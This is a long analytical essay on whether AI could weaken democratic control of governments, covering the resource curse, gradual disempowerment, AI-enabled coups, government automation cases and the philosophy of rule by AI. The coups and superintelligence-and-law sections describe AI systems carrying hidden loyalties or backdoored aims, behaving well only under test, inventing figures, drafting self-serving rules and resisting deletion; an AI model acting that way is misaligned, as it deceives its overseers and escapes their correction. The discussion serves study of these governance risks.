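*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) used the same data and found that this conclusion holds only until about 1980. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and until the 1970s a few international companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without much oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. When Andersen and Ross raised their threshold for an oil producer from $100 to $500 per person, the rate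 for non-producers was five times that for producers.

They also point out that the study of 53 countries had no comparison group. Many of those countries became more democratic, but countries without oil democratized further and faster in the same period.

This reply is convincing because the theory concerns governments that receive oil money, and governments received little of it for most of the period that Haber and Menaldo studied. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, a review of the field, Ross (2013) concludes that there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. But prolonging a dictatorship is different from causing a democracy to collapse, so the research gives people in established democracies much less reason to expect that they would lose their rights because of money from AI.

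### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from governments to society as a whole. People influence the economy, culture and the state deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also have influence simply because these systems cannot work without them. Kulveit and colleagues think that this second kind is easy to overlook because it has never been absent, and that AI could remove it without any AI system disobeying its instructions.

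The argument starts with the economy. Workers have received about 60 percent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, so people both produce and buy most of what the economy makes. Once AI can do nearly all mental work, companies that insist on human supervision will lose business to faster and cheaper rivals. Employers and students will also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over. As wages disappear, most people's spending will too, and companies will produce more for the machines' owners or for other machines.

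Workers might see little warning in their wages. In a simulation based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first, because people become more productive at the tasks machines cannot yet do, and then collapse shortly before full automation. Workers would have the most power to demand protection before the collapse, when they would seem to need it least.

Culture has so far depended on people too. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep such a belief in circulation whatever happened to its human followers. These systems could also become many people's closest companions and main source of news, and so shape what voters want.

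The state would then lose its own reasons to look after people, because AI companies would pay most of the taxes and machines would do much of the work of the police and army. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean. The laws could become so complicated that nobody could follow them without AI help. Officials might also lose the ability to judge such advice once they had stopped making decisions themselves. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) proposes reducing this danger by reserving some important decisions for human deliberation.

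Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a healthy part of society could correct the others. They argue that if a government taxed AI companies to support people who had lost their jobs, the problem would only shift, because people would depend on the government for their income while the government no longer depended on them for taxes. If the government regulated AI-made culture, it would gain power over what citizens read and believe. More direct democracy would give voters greater control of the state, but would also make the state more vulnerable to anyone who could manipulate voters. AI companies could also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

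In the milder outcome, people are richer than ever but have little say in decisions. In the worse one, they cannot afford land, energy or food because machines use these resources more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

The argument rests on a series of plausible but unmeasured mechanisms, some stronger than others. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while people still did a third of the work, they could still go on strike. The claim that cautious companies will lose to reckless ones also assumes that no law binds them all. A national law could bind the companies within one country, but competition between countries is harder to control, and Kulveit and colleagues expect restrictions on AI to be mainly stopgaps unless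 many countries adopt them.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) make the comparison with oil explicit in *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that governments and companies look after people because people bring them money or can threaten their hold on power through elections or revolt. AI would weaken the financial reason by replacing workers, starting with junior office staff and moving up to managers. Governments would then earn more by helping AI companies than by educating children.

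Drago and Laine use teaching to show why certain jobs may not be safe even if, as some people argue, customers will always want a human to do them. Parents may well go on preferring human teachers, but that will not keep teachers in work if parents have no wages and the government has no financial reason to fund schools.

They expect AI to affect governments more than oil did. Oil runs out, so even a dictator has some reason to develop other industries, and he needs people to drill for it and guard the wells. AI would keep improving, and could eventually do the work of the drillers and guards.

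Norway is the best-known counterexample. It discovered large oil reserves in the late 1960s and remained a democracy. By early 2025 its oil fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per inhabitant. The economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, attributes this success partly to institutions Norway already had, including a stable democracy, a competent civil service with little corruption and a free press. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not.

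Norway shows that a democracy can control a large new source of income, but it is not a full test of the intelligence curse. Oil provides only about 30 percent of its government's revenue, compared with about 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax, so their government still needs them. Kuwait is closer to the case that worries Drago and Laine, since oil provides most of its government's revenue. Kuwait's parliament was unusually powerful for a Gulf monarchy until the emir suspended it in May 2024.

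Some dictators with oil do provide for their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 a year. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog think that rulers such as Oman's sultan built welfare states because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect people from an AI-rich dictator, who could detect plots early and put down an uprising with drones. In the table of the elite's choices above, Oman's sultan was in the first row, and a future sultan might be in the third.

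Public pensions are a better reason to doubt the intelligence curse. Pensioners do little paid work and most are too old to fight, yet governments in rich democracies spend an average of about 8 percent of GDP on their pensions. Politicians support this spending largely because pensioners vote, and because younger voters have parents and expect to grow old. A defender of the theory can reply that workers still pay for these pensions and that no democracy has had an electorate made up almost entirely of people it did not need. Both points are true, but the lack of a precedent also means that nobody knows what such a democracy would do.

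### When nobody can refuse an order

Today, a ruler who wanted to cancel elections would need thousands of people to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this obstacle. Unlike gradual disempowerment, a coup is a seizure of power, but gradually replacing soldiers and officials with AI would make this kind of coup possible. Davidson and colleagues say the danger depends on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025.

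Refusals can matter even when someone else carries out the order. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy refused and left office. A third official dismissed the prosecutor, but the public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new one, and Nixon resigned ten months later. An AI system in the attorney general's place might have dismissed the prosecutor immediately, and no one would have resigned in protest.

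Davidson and colleagues describe how an army could lose its ability to refuse illegal orders even if nobody plans a coup. During a confrontation with a rival country, officials hurry to replace soldiers with robots. The head of state insists, as commander-in-chief, that the robots obey his orders. The developers train them to obey both him and the law but do not settle which comes first, so in some situations the robots will follow an illegal order. Once such an army had put a ruler in power, strikes would achieve little because machines could do the strikers' work. The ruler could also replace the people who had helped with the coup.

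The loyalty might also be secret. The head of an AI company could instruct its systems to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones, including those the company sold to the army. Researchers have already trained models whose aims stay hidden until a chosen moment, though these are simple demonstrations.

The best reply is that machines might refuse illegal orders more reliably than people do. Soldiers have taken part in many coups and massacres, often because they feared punishment, whereas a machine has no family to threaten or pension to lose. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to train AI systems to follow the law and to let outsiders test the systems for hidden loyalties. But officials may disagree about what the law requires, especially in a constitutional crisis, and someone could feed a machine false information about what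 was happening.

Copying a model makes any mistake in this training much more serious. Suppose a coup needs ten commanders to cooperate, and each decides independently, with an even chance of refusing. The chance that all ten cooperate is (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand. If copies of one AI model hold all ten posts and decide alike, the chance is one in two. With three independently developed models, all of which must cooperate, it is one in eight. Real commanders influence one another, so the true difference is smaller, but this difference is why Davidson and colleagues want armies to buy AI from several suppliers. They also want rules to prevent any one person from commanding enough military AI to carry out a coup.

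### Whether voters could tax and redistribute the gains

Even if hardly anyone had a job, voters in a democracy would still have the legal power to tax AI companies and share out the money. They could probably afford to. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which workers receive 60. AI then raises output to 300 but cuts total wages to 30. A tax of about 11 percent on the other 270 units would replace the lost wages.

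Drago and Laine object that governments would be afraid to impose such a tax, because countries that taxed AI companies lightly would pull ahead. Tax revenue from company profits grew despite earlier tax competition, but AI may be harder to tax than ordinary profits if governments think their military strength depends on it.

Dependence on government payments is a more serious problem, since a government could threaten to withhold them from its opponents. This would be harder if the law entitled everyone to the same amount. Alaska has paid nearly all its residents an equal yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut that year's payment roughly in half to help close a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. Two years later Alaskans elected a governor who had promised larger dividends. The dividend was not a secure legal right,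 but voters could still punish a politician for cutting it.

Redistribution therefore addresses the fear of poverty better than the fear of powerlessness. It depends on elections, because a government that could safely ignore them could also stop the payments. Voters would be in a stronger position if they established the tax and the right to an equal share while the economy still needed their work. Korinek and Suh's simulation suggests that they would have to act while wages were still rising.

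### Citizens with AI of their own

AI could also help ordinary people keep watch on their rulers. A local newspaper with two reporters could have an AI read every contract the city signed and flag those that went to the mayor's friends. Opposition parties could check a budget overnight. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent people's individual interests in negotiations too fast or complicated for them to follow. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that answers to its individual user and make it available to as many people as possible.

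Such tools would help most where the law already gives citizens some power. A newspaper that discovers a crooked contract needs a prosecutor willing to bring a case and a court that the mayor will obey. An AI delegate could tell a minister exactly what its user wanted without giving the minister a reason to agree. Citizens might also rely on a company that the government could pressure, and the government would probably have more computing power and better access to private data. Davidson and colleagues therefore want legislatures to have their own technical experts and several independent bodies to have access to the most capable systems, so that no president or company has sole access.

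AI could help both protesters and the police, as the internet did. Which side gets more help probably depends on whether the police need a judge's permission to search people's messages.

### What would tell the two sides apart

Drago and Laine propose companies' share of government revenue as a warning sign. If it rose from the present OECD average of about 12 percent towards the share that oil provides in Norway or Saudi Arabia, they would conclude that the curse was taking hold. But it would also rise if voters were successfully taxing AI and sharing out the proceeds, so a rise could mean either failure or success. A fall in workers' share of income has the same weakness as a warning sign.

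Kulveit and colleagues suggest other measures, including the complexity of laws, the role of AI in policing and policy, and whether elections still change what governments do. Laws were becoming longer and harder to read well before AI, so complexity alone would prove little. It would be more informative to watch what happens after people lose their economic importance, especially when they disagree with their government.

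| What to watch | If institutions are becoming hollow | If citizens keep control |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on schools, health and income support | Falls behind as the economy grows | Grows with the economy |
| Elections | New governments leave policy on AI and taxes much as it was | New governments can reverse it |
| Advice from AI systems | Ministers and courts never reject it, or reject it without effect | They sometimes reject it, and officials comply |
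| Protests and strikes | Stop winning concessions | Still win some |
| Police and army | One person's orders are enough | Other people or independent systems can block an illegal order |

A single country's experience would be hard to interpret, because spending and protest change for many reasons. It would be better to compare countries whose governments come to rely on AI profits early with otherwise similar countries whose governments do not, as Andersen and Ross did with oil. Researchers would need to examine democracies and dictatorships separately. If the intelligence curse affects even strong democracies, their spending on citizens and respect for elections should decline once AI profits replace wages, whereas neither should decline if Norway is the better guide.

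Oil's effect on governments became clear only after decades of data, and AI might change governments faster. The number of people who could still refuse an illegal order is easier to check in advance, since it depends on how an army and a civil service assign their work. Keeping those people would cost money and might make the government slower, so a government under pressure from rivals would be tempted to let them go.

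## What governments have done with AI, and to AI companies, 2016 to 2026

Governments began removing officials from routine decisions well before machines could do their work properly. In Australia and the Netherlands, this harmed hundreds of thousands of people before courts and parliaments stopped it. Since then, Albania has given a chatbot the title of minister, the United Arab Emirates has planned to use AI to draft its laws, and the United States has begun making demands of the companies that build the most capable systems.

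### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2016 the Australian government automated its search for people it had overpaid in welfare, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but tax records often showed only a total for the year, so the system divided that total by 26. If a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits, the system would average her income to $1,000 a fortnight, and she would seem to have hidden $1,000 each time she claimed. The welfare department asked people in her position to prove otherwise, sometimes years later, and demanded money if they could not.

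The calculation used simple arithmetic, not AI. Officials had previously checked such mismatches themselves, but under Robodebt the computer's figure usually became the decision unless the person refuted it. The government raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people. Two mothers told a later inquiry that their sons had killed themselves after receiving demands.

The department's lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled against averaging in individual cases, but the department neither appealed nor changed its method. It did not concede in the Federal Court that a debt calculated by averaging was unlawful until November 2019. The government then closed the scheme and repaid the money. In 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called Robodebt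 "crude and cruel".

The Dutch tax authority used something closer to AI, a self-learning model that from 2013 scored applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to contain errors. Applicants without Dutch nationality got higher scores. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications without knowing why they had scored so high, but still decided whether to stop a family's payments. They read the law so strictly that a missing signature could oblige parents to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros.

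This harshness predated the model, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. Two persistent members of parliament and a few journalists exposed it. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the next month, although its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next one.

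To their credit, human institutions corrected both failures, but they took years to do so, and some had first defended the practice. A more intelligent system would have noticed that people's incomes vary, but this might not have protected anyone, because the Australian department had already been warned. Correction also depended on people understanding what had gone wrong, which was easy when the error was dividing annual income by 26 but harder in the Netherlands, where officials could not have explained any of the risk scores.

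### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet and make public tenders "100% incorruptible". Diella had started that January as a chatbot on the government's public services website. On 18 September its avatar, a woman in traditional dress, appeared on screens in parliament to deliver a speech. Opposition members banged on their tables, and the session ended after 25 minutes. Parliament still passed the cabinet's programme, with 82 votes in a chamber of 140, according to Fortune (2025).

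The speech called Diella "constitutional", but DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) points out that Albania's constitution requires every minister to be a natural person. The president's decree appointing the new ministers did not mention Diella. An earlier decree, quoted in Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*, made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella. Any decision made in Diella's name was therefore legally Rama's.

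There may have been no such decisions. Shehu's *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026) cites an IT expert who knew of no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker. Charter97 (2026), a Belarusian news site, reports that the German Council on Foreign Relations credited Diella with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. This claim is hard to reconcile with IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which found in August that the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

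Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking bribes. Diella's own development is not among the suspect contracts, and the investigation was still open in August. Separately, the actor Anila Bisha sued the government for €1 million, saying she had licensed her face and voice for a website assistant, not for a minister. Rama was still defending the project at the United Nations in September 2026, as Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports.

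Albania's experience is poor evidence that machines are replacing ministers. Unlike the British Crown, which kept its office after losing its power, Diella received a title with neither office nor power. The case does show why an incorruptible machine would not make a government honest. Software can't be bribed, but the people who write the requirements for each tender, supply the data and run the servers can be. EUISS, the European Union's security research institute, says Diella would also sort and frame the information that reaches politicians, making countless "micro-decisions" that nobody directly oversees. A corrupt official could hide behind those decisions more easily than behind a human colleague, who might expose the corruption.

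### Laws drafted by AI

In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, unanimously passed a law about stolen water meters. One councillor then revealed that ChatGPT had written it, which the other members had not known when they voted.

The United Arab Emirates announced a much larger plan in April 2025. A new Regulatory Intelligence Office would build a system linking the country's laws to court rulings and public services, so AI could track the effects of each law and suggest amendments. The government expected this to make lawmaking up to 70 percent faster. It also said an AI system would join the cabinet as an adviser from January 2026.

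Final authority remains with the cabinet and the rulers of the seven emirates. The Federal National Council, the country's nearest equivalent to a parliament, can only advise, so the plan takes little power from elected legislators. The same speed would be more of a threat in a democracy, because much of the time a bill spends in parliament gives opponents a chance to read it and object.

### What people tell pollsters

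Surveys have found considerable support for giving political power to AI, but the level of support depends heavily on the question. In 2019 IE University in Spain asked about 2,600 adults in eight European countries whether they would let an AI make important decisions about running their country, and a quarter were in favour. In 2021 it asked 2,769 people in eleven countries, including China and the United States, about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving the seats to an AI with access to their data. Of the Europeans, 51 percent were in favour. In Spain 66 percent supported the idea, while in Britain 69 percent opposed it.

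Support may not have doubled in two years, because the later question also included having fewer politicians, which many people would welcome regardless of who took the seats. The samples averaged about 250 people per country, so each national figure could easily be off by six points, even with perfect random sampling.

Americans were more sceptical when the Pew Research Center asked about particular tasks. In its June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, about 60 percent thought AI should play no role in deciding how to govern the country. But 70 percent accepted at least a small role for it in searching for fraud in benefit claims, the kind of work that had gone wrong in Australia and the Netherlands.

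People who say they prefer AI may mostly be expressing dislike of those now in charge. EUISS reports that 60 percent of Albanians distrust their parliament, which helps explain why promising an incorruptible AI minister appealed to Rama. None of these questions covered whether people would still want AI in office if they could never vote it out.

### The Habermas Machine

In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind reported that they had tested AI in a more modest role, helping people find out what they agree on. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that legitimate decisions come from free and reasoned discussion. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, describes the experiments, which involved more than 5,000 people in Britain.

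Participants worked in groups of about five. Each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted several statements that the group might endorse, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined these predictions and showed the group the top statements. Members criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it.

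Participants preferred the machine's statement to one by a human mediator 56 percent of the time, and found it clearer and fairer. After the process, the groups' opinions were less divided. The revised statements gave the minority's objections more weight than its share of the group. The results were similar in an online citizens' assembly of about 200 people chosen to resemble the British population.

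An advantage of 56 to 44 is modest, especially since the human mediators were other participants with a financial incentive to write well, not professionals. The groups also made no binding decisions. Arrow's theorem still applied to the machine, because the voting rule it used, the Schulze method, lets people's views of a third option affect how two others are ranked.

Later research suggests two difficulties. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany and found them less willing to join a discussion if AI ran it, and more likely to expect it to be poor. People who already liked AI were less put off, so AI-run assemblies might attract an unrepresentative group. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 language models could persuade people on political issues, using nearly 77,000 participants in Britain. The methods that made models more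 persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. An AI that can find a group's common ground might also be able to change its members' views, and no one could tell which it had done from a statement that everyone signed.

### American pressure on AI companies

Governments have also started using their authority over AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an agreement known as the White House Accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The vice president said that day that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

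The Accord at first contained no dates. On 3 December a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, agreed the first dates with the companies. By 31 December each company must have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty.

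Auditors whom a company chooses and pays have a reason not to upset it. Financial auditors have the same problem, but the law punishes companies that publish false accounts. The Accord has no legal force, so it is mainly a record of what the companies were willing to promise. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to change that.

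The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, can issue subpoenas, which courts can enforce, unlike voluntary promises. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, and Axios reported later that month that it was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the investigation might lead to changes in how it designs its models. The commission could act without a new AI law because it already had power over unfair or deceptive business practices.

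On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop several companies from developing more advanced AI. According to Claims Journal, they rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity. Only a court could grant the order they want. Such an order, and the companies' response to it, would show much more about who is in charge than the Accord can.

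### Whether governments depend too much on the companies

In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), the legal scholar Scott Veitch argues that AI is escaping the control of both democratic and authoritarian states. Drawing on Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, Veitch points out that large technology companies can move between countries while enforcement stays divided among small agencies. Governments also buy surveillance and security systems from these companies and would rather not discuss them in public. Trade-secret law helps both sides keep quiet about them.

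Albania is an extreme case of this dependence. Diella runs on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's computers, and the government said in a speech published by the Council of Ministers that Nvidia would help develop it further. The US government has far more power over these companies than Albania does, but it is becoming a customer too. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations. If other agencies followed, one might eventually use a company's model to write the rules for that company.

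Veitch also makes the more radical claim that the law cannot apply to autonomous AI at all. On this view, an AI agent's behaviour is neither legal nor illegal, because the agent is not a legal person, has no intentions in the law's sense and does not fear punishment. But the law can hold owners responsible for things that are not legal persons. Courts make a dog's owner pay when the dog bites someone, and a legislature could make companies liable for whatever their AI agents do. In practice, this works only while someone can trace an agent to an owner and the owner can still control it.

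### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most influential case that institutions will keep control of AI. They distinguish inventing new methods from building products and from the slow spread of those products through society. Electric motors took about forty years to transform factories, because owners first had to rebuild the factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals, courts and ministries have to test it, decide who is responsible for it and retrain their staff.

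They also deny that intelligence amounts to power. They expect people to limit what AI systems may do, and to spend more and more of their work directing and checking them. Superintelligence would not simply take over government, because nobody would have to connect it to the army or the tax office without safeguards.

The adoption figures for 2026 fit this account well. Only a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures published in December, and Gallup found that 16 percent of employees used it every day. Capability has grown much faster. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor expected capability to grow faster than use, so this gap is consistent with their view.

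AI companies are a harder case for the argument that institutions slow the adoption of AI. Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's new code in September 2026. No hospital board or ministry has to approve that work, and if it produced a system able to overpower governments, slow adoption elsewhere would not help. Robodebt is also a problem for the argument. A government applied a bad system to hundreds of thousands of poor people because it promised to save money, and the institutions that should have slowed it down acted only afterwards.

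Even where adoption is slow, the theory mainly predicts when institutions will change, rather than what they will become. Gradual disempowerment requires only steady adoption, and a ministry that hands its work to machines over thirty years could become as dependent on them as one that does so in three.

### AI agents as subjects, makers and enforcers of law

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to take several roles in the legal system at once if they eventually surpass people at legal work and have wide freedom to act. They would be subjects of law in practice, because an agent that invents sales forecasts to impress investors does something that would be fraud if a person did it. They would use the law by making contracts and perhaps bringing lawsuits. They would also write laws, interpret them and decide whom to enforce them against.

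AI agents subject to the law might not respond to punishment. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised people who wanted to understand the law to see it as a "bad man" does, caring only about the penalties. A court could order someone to disable or delete an agent, but that might be impossible if the agent were more capable than the people trying, and the agent might not mind anyway. Kolt therefore considers the British philosopher H. L. A. Hart's idea that people in a healthy legal system take an "internal point of view", treating the law as a standard for judging their own conduct. An agent with that attitude would obey the law even when nobody was watching.

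It is hard to tell such an agent from one that behaves well only when tested, since current models can often recognise a test. Even perfect obedience might not be enough. Kolt borrows an example from the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines giving an AI all the world's laws and financial data and telling it to make as much money as it legally can. It might find loopholes so complicated that no legislator ever noticed them.

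AI agents that make laws could have an interest in the outcome. An agent drafting rules for cryptocurrency might relax them to make its own transactions easier. Many agents would probably run on the same few models, and if copies of one model both drafted a statute and judged a case under it, the court would be a weak check on the legislature. The "constitution" that Anthropic uses to guide Claude is already a small precedent, since it lists several Claude models among its contributors. It does not make obeying the law an absolute constraint, though Kolt notes that legislators could require companies to put legal compliance first.

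Kolt also describes how superhuman lawmaking could undermine the rule of law even if every statute had a good purpose. The rules might change faster than people could learn them, rest on reasoning no human could follow, or require precautions only a machine could take. Rules that adjusted to each person and moment would no longer be general or public, and Kolt thinks they would amount to arbitrary power.

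Enforcement by agents that detected every offence would make this worse. They could punish people before anyone could challenge an unjust rule, and civil disobedience would become almost impossible. Robodebt's victims had time to find lawyers and journalists partly because the department was slow and made its mistakes publicly.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving AI agents rights to own property, make contracts and sue, so that the agents would gain more from trading with people than from fighting them. Kolt thinks this could backfire. Legislatures gave companies legal rights for similarly practical reasons, and companies then used their money and lawyers to shape the law in their own favour. AI agents could do the same, and a legislature that later wanted to withdraw their rights might need their help to draft the bill.

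## Whether rule by a wiser machine could be legitimate

Suppose an AI government lowered unemployment and shortened hospital queues, and its courts convicted fewer innocent people than those of any human government. Most people would want to keep those results, but they might still deny that the system was legitimate in the normative sense, meaning that it had the right to rule. Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about whether greater wisdom gives some people the right to rule others.

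### Plato's navigator and Brennan's jury

In the *Republic*, written around 375 BC, Plato compared a democratic city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none of them has learned to navigate. They call the one man who has studied the stars and winds a useless stargazer. Plato wanted philosophers to rule after an education lasting until they were fifty, and he denied them private property so that office would not make them rich. His *Statesman* adds that a ruler with true knowledge of government may act without written laws or the subjects' consent, just as a doctor is still a doctor when the patient resists the cure.

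In the *Laws*, his last work, Plato doubted that such rulers existed. He thought human nature would drive anyone with unchecked power to serve himself, so he settled for government by law as second best. In the twentieth century, the American political scientist Robert Dahl argued similarly that no identifiable group had shown the competence needed to rule. Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that a superintelligence might have the knowledge that human guardians lack. Opponents of its rule would then need an objection that applies even to a competent guardian.

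One objection to rule by experts is that a ship's passengers should choose the port, even if only the navigator knows how to reach it. Plato would answer that philosophers also know which goals are good. An AI would need the same moral knowledge, and people who disagree about morality would probably disagree about whether the AI had it.

In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff calls rule by the people who know best "epistocracy". The philosopher Jason Brennan defends it by comparing voters to a jury. If jurors ignored the evidence or convicted a man because they disliked his face, he would have no duty to accept the verdict. Voters also make decisions that the state forces on other people, so Brennan thinks ignorant and irrational voters should not have that power. According to *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he considers epistocracy at least less unjust than universal suffrage.

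Brennan's argument supports rule by an AI less than it seems to. If the standard of competence is fixed, many people meet it, and the AI has no special claim to rule. If the standard rises with the ability of the best available ruler, as in Wikler's case of the enhanced majority, everyone else falls short, including Brennan's well-informed voters. But the AI does not gain a right to rule just because nobody else is fit to.

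### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered a more promising defence. In *The Problem of Authority*, he describes the difficulty as how anyone could justify subjecting their own will to someone else's. His answer, the "service conception", is that an authority is legitimate if it helps people do what they already have reason to do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) illustrates this with taxes. People already have reason to give a fair share of their resources to the common good, but they would struggle to work out that share alone. If a government sets a fair and efficient tax, they do better by obeying it than by following their own estimates. Taxpayers should therefore let the government's demand replace their estimates rather than weigh it as one more opinion.

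Raz added two conditions. The first, independence, is that getting the right answer must matter more than deciding for oneself. A man should choose his own friends, for example, even if government psychologists could choose them better. The second is that people must be able to find out that the authority passes the test, because otherwise they would be obeying the right ruler only by luck. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani 2021) examines this second condition.

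None of these conditions requires a human ruler, and people could judge an AI by its record without following its reasoning. Its authority would also vary by subject and by person. An AI might have authority over most people's tax bills but none over their religion, and it would have less authority over someone who understood a subject better than it did.

The hardest condition for an AI to meet is that people must be able to know whether its rule is justified. Rost argues that a powerful system would change the economy so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it, and that it could also influence the statistics people use to judge it. Placani doubts that even human authorities can meet this condition, because people may have no way to compare the value of better results with the value of deciding for themselves. The problem is more serious for some tasks than others,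 since residents can see whether their town floods but might wait forty years to learn whether a pension reform worked.

The service test may also approve the wrong rulers. The encyclopedia describes George, a man who opposes the Nazis but agrees to run their chemical weapons factory because he would do it worse than anyone else. Following their orders slows production, which is what he has most reason to do, yet the Nazis have no rightful authority over him. Some of Raz's defenders reply that an authority must also be trustworthy and accept responsibility for its power. Engineers might build a trustworthy AI, but it is unclear what accepting responsibility would mean for software that nobody can punish.

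### "What makes you boss?"

David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, thinks Plato's argument fails because knowing best does not give someone the right to rule. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he grants that an expert may be right about what the law should be, but asks, "what makes you boss?" If being right were enough and Catholicism were true, Catholics would have the right to rule everyone else.

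Estlund says in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that a boss's power can be justified, but not by "because I know best". A claim to expertise justifies power only if it is acceptable to a wide range of reasonable people, including many who are mistaken. For example, college graduates might share some bias that nobody has yet identified, and a citizen could reasonably worry about this even if the worry were unfounded. A citizen could reasonably have the same worry about an AI that a few companies had trained and tested.

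His opponent in that exchange, the economist Bryan Caplan, replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that knowing best is a better reason to rule than "because there are more of us". The philosopher Thomas Mulligan argues that Estlund's standard would rule out democracy too, along with every other plausible form of government. Estlund defends majority rule on the ground that it doesn't rank citizens. Someone who loses one vote may win the next, whereas rule by experts puts some people permanently under others.

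This defence works better against a human elite than against a machine. An AI that ruled everyone would not place any citizen above another, unless its trainers or owners controlled its decisions. But citizens would still have to accept that it knew better than all of them, and Estlund's test applies to that claim.

The philosopher Thomas Christiano bases his case for democracy on equality. People disagree about justice, and each is fallible and tends to favour their own interests. A society should therefore settle disputes in a way that treats everyone as an equal and lets them see that it does. Arrow's theorem shows that voting does this imperfectly, but anyone can check that each ballot counts once. Someone who overrides the result puts their own judgment above everyone else's. An AI might weigh everyone's interests equally, but people who could not follow its reasoning would have to take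 this on trust.

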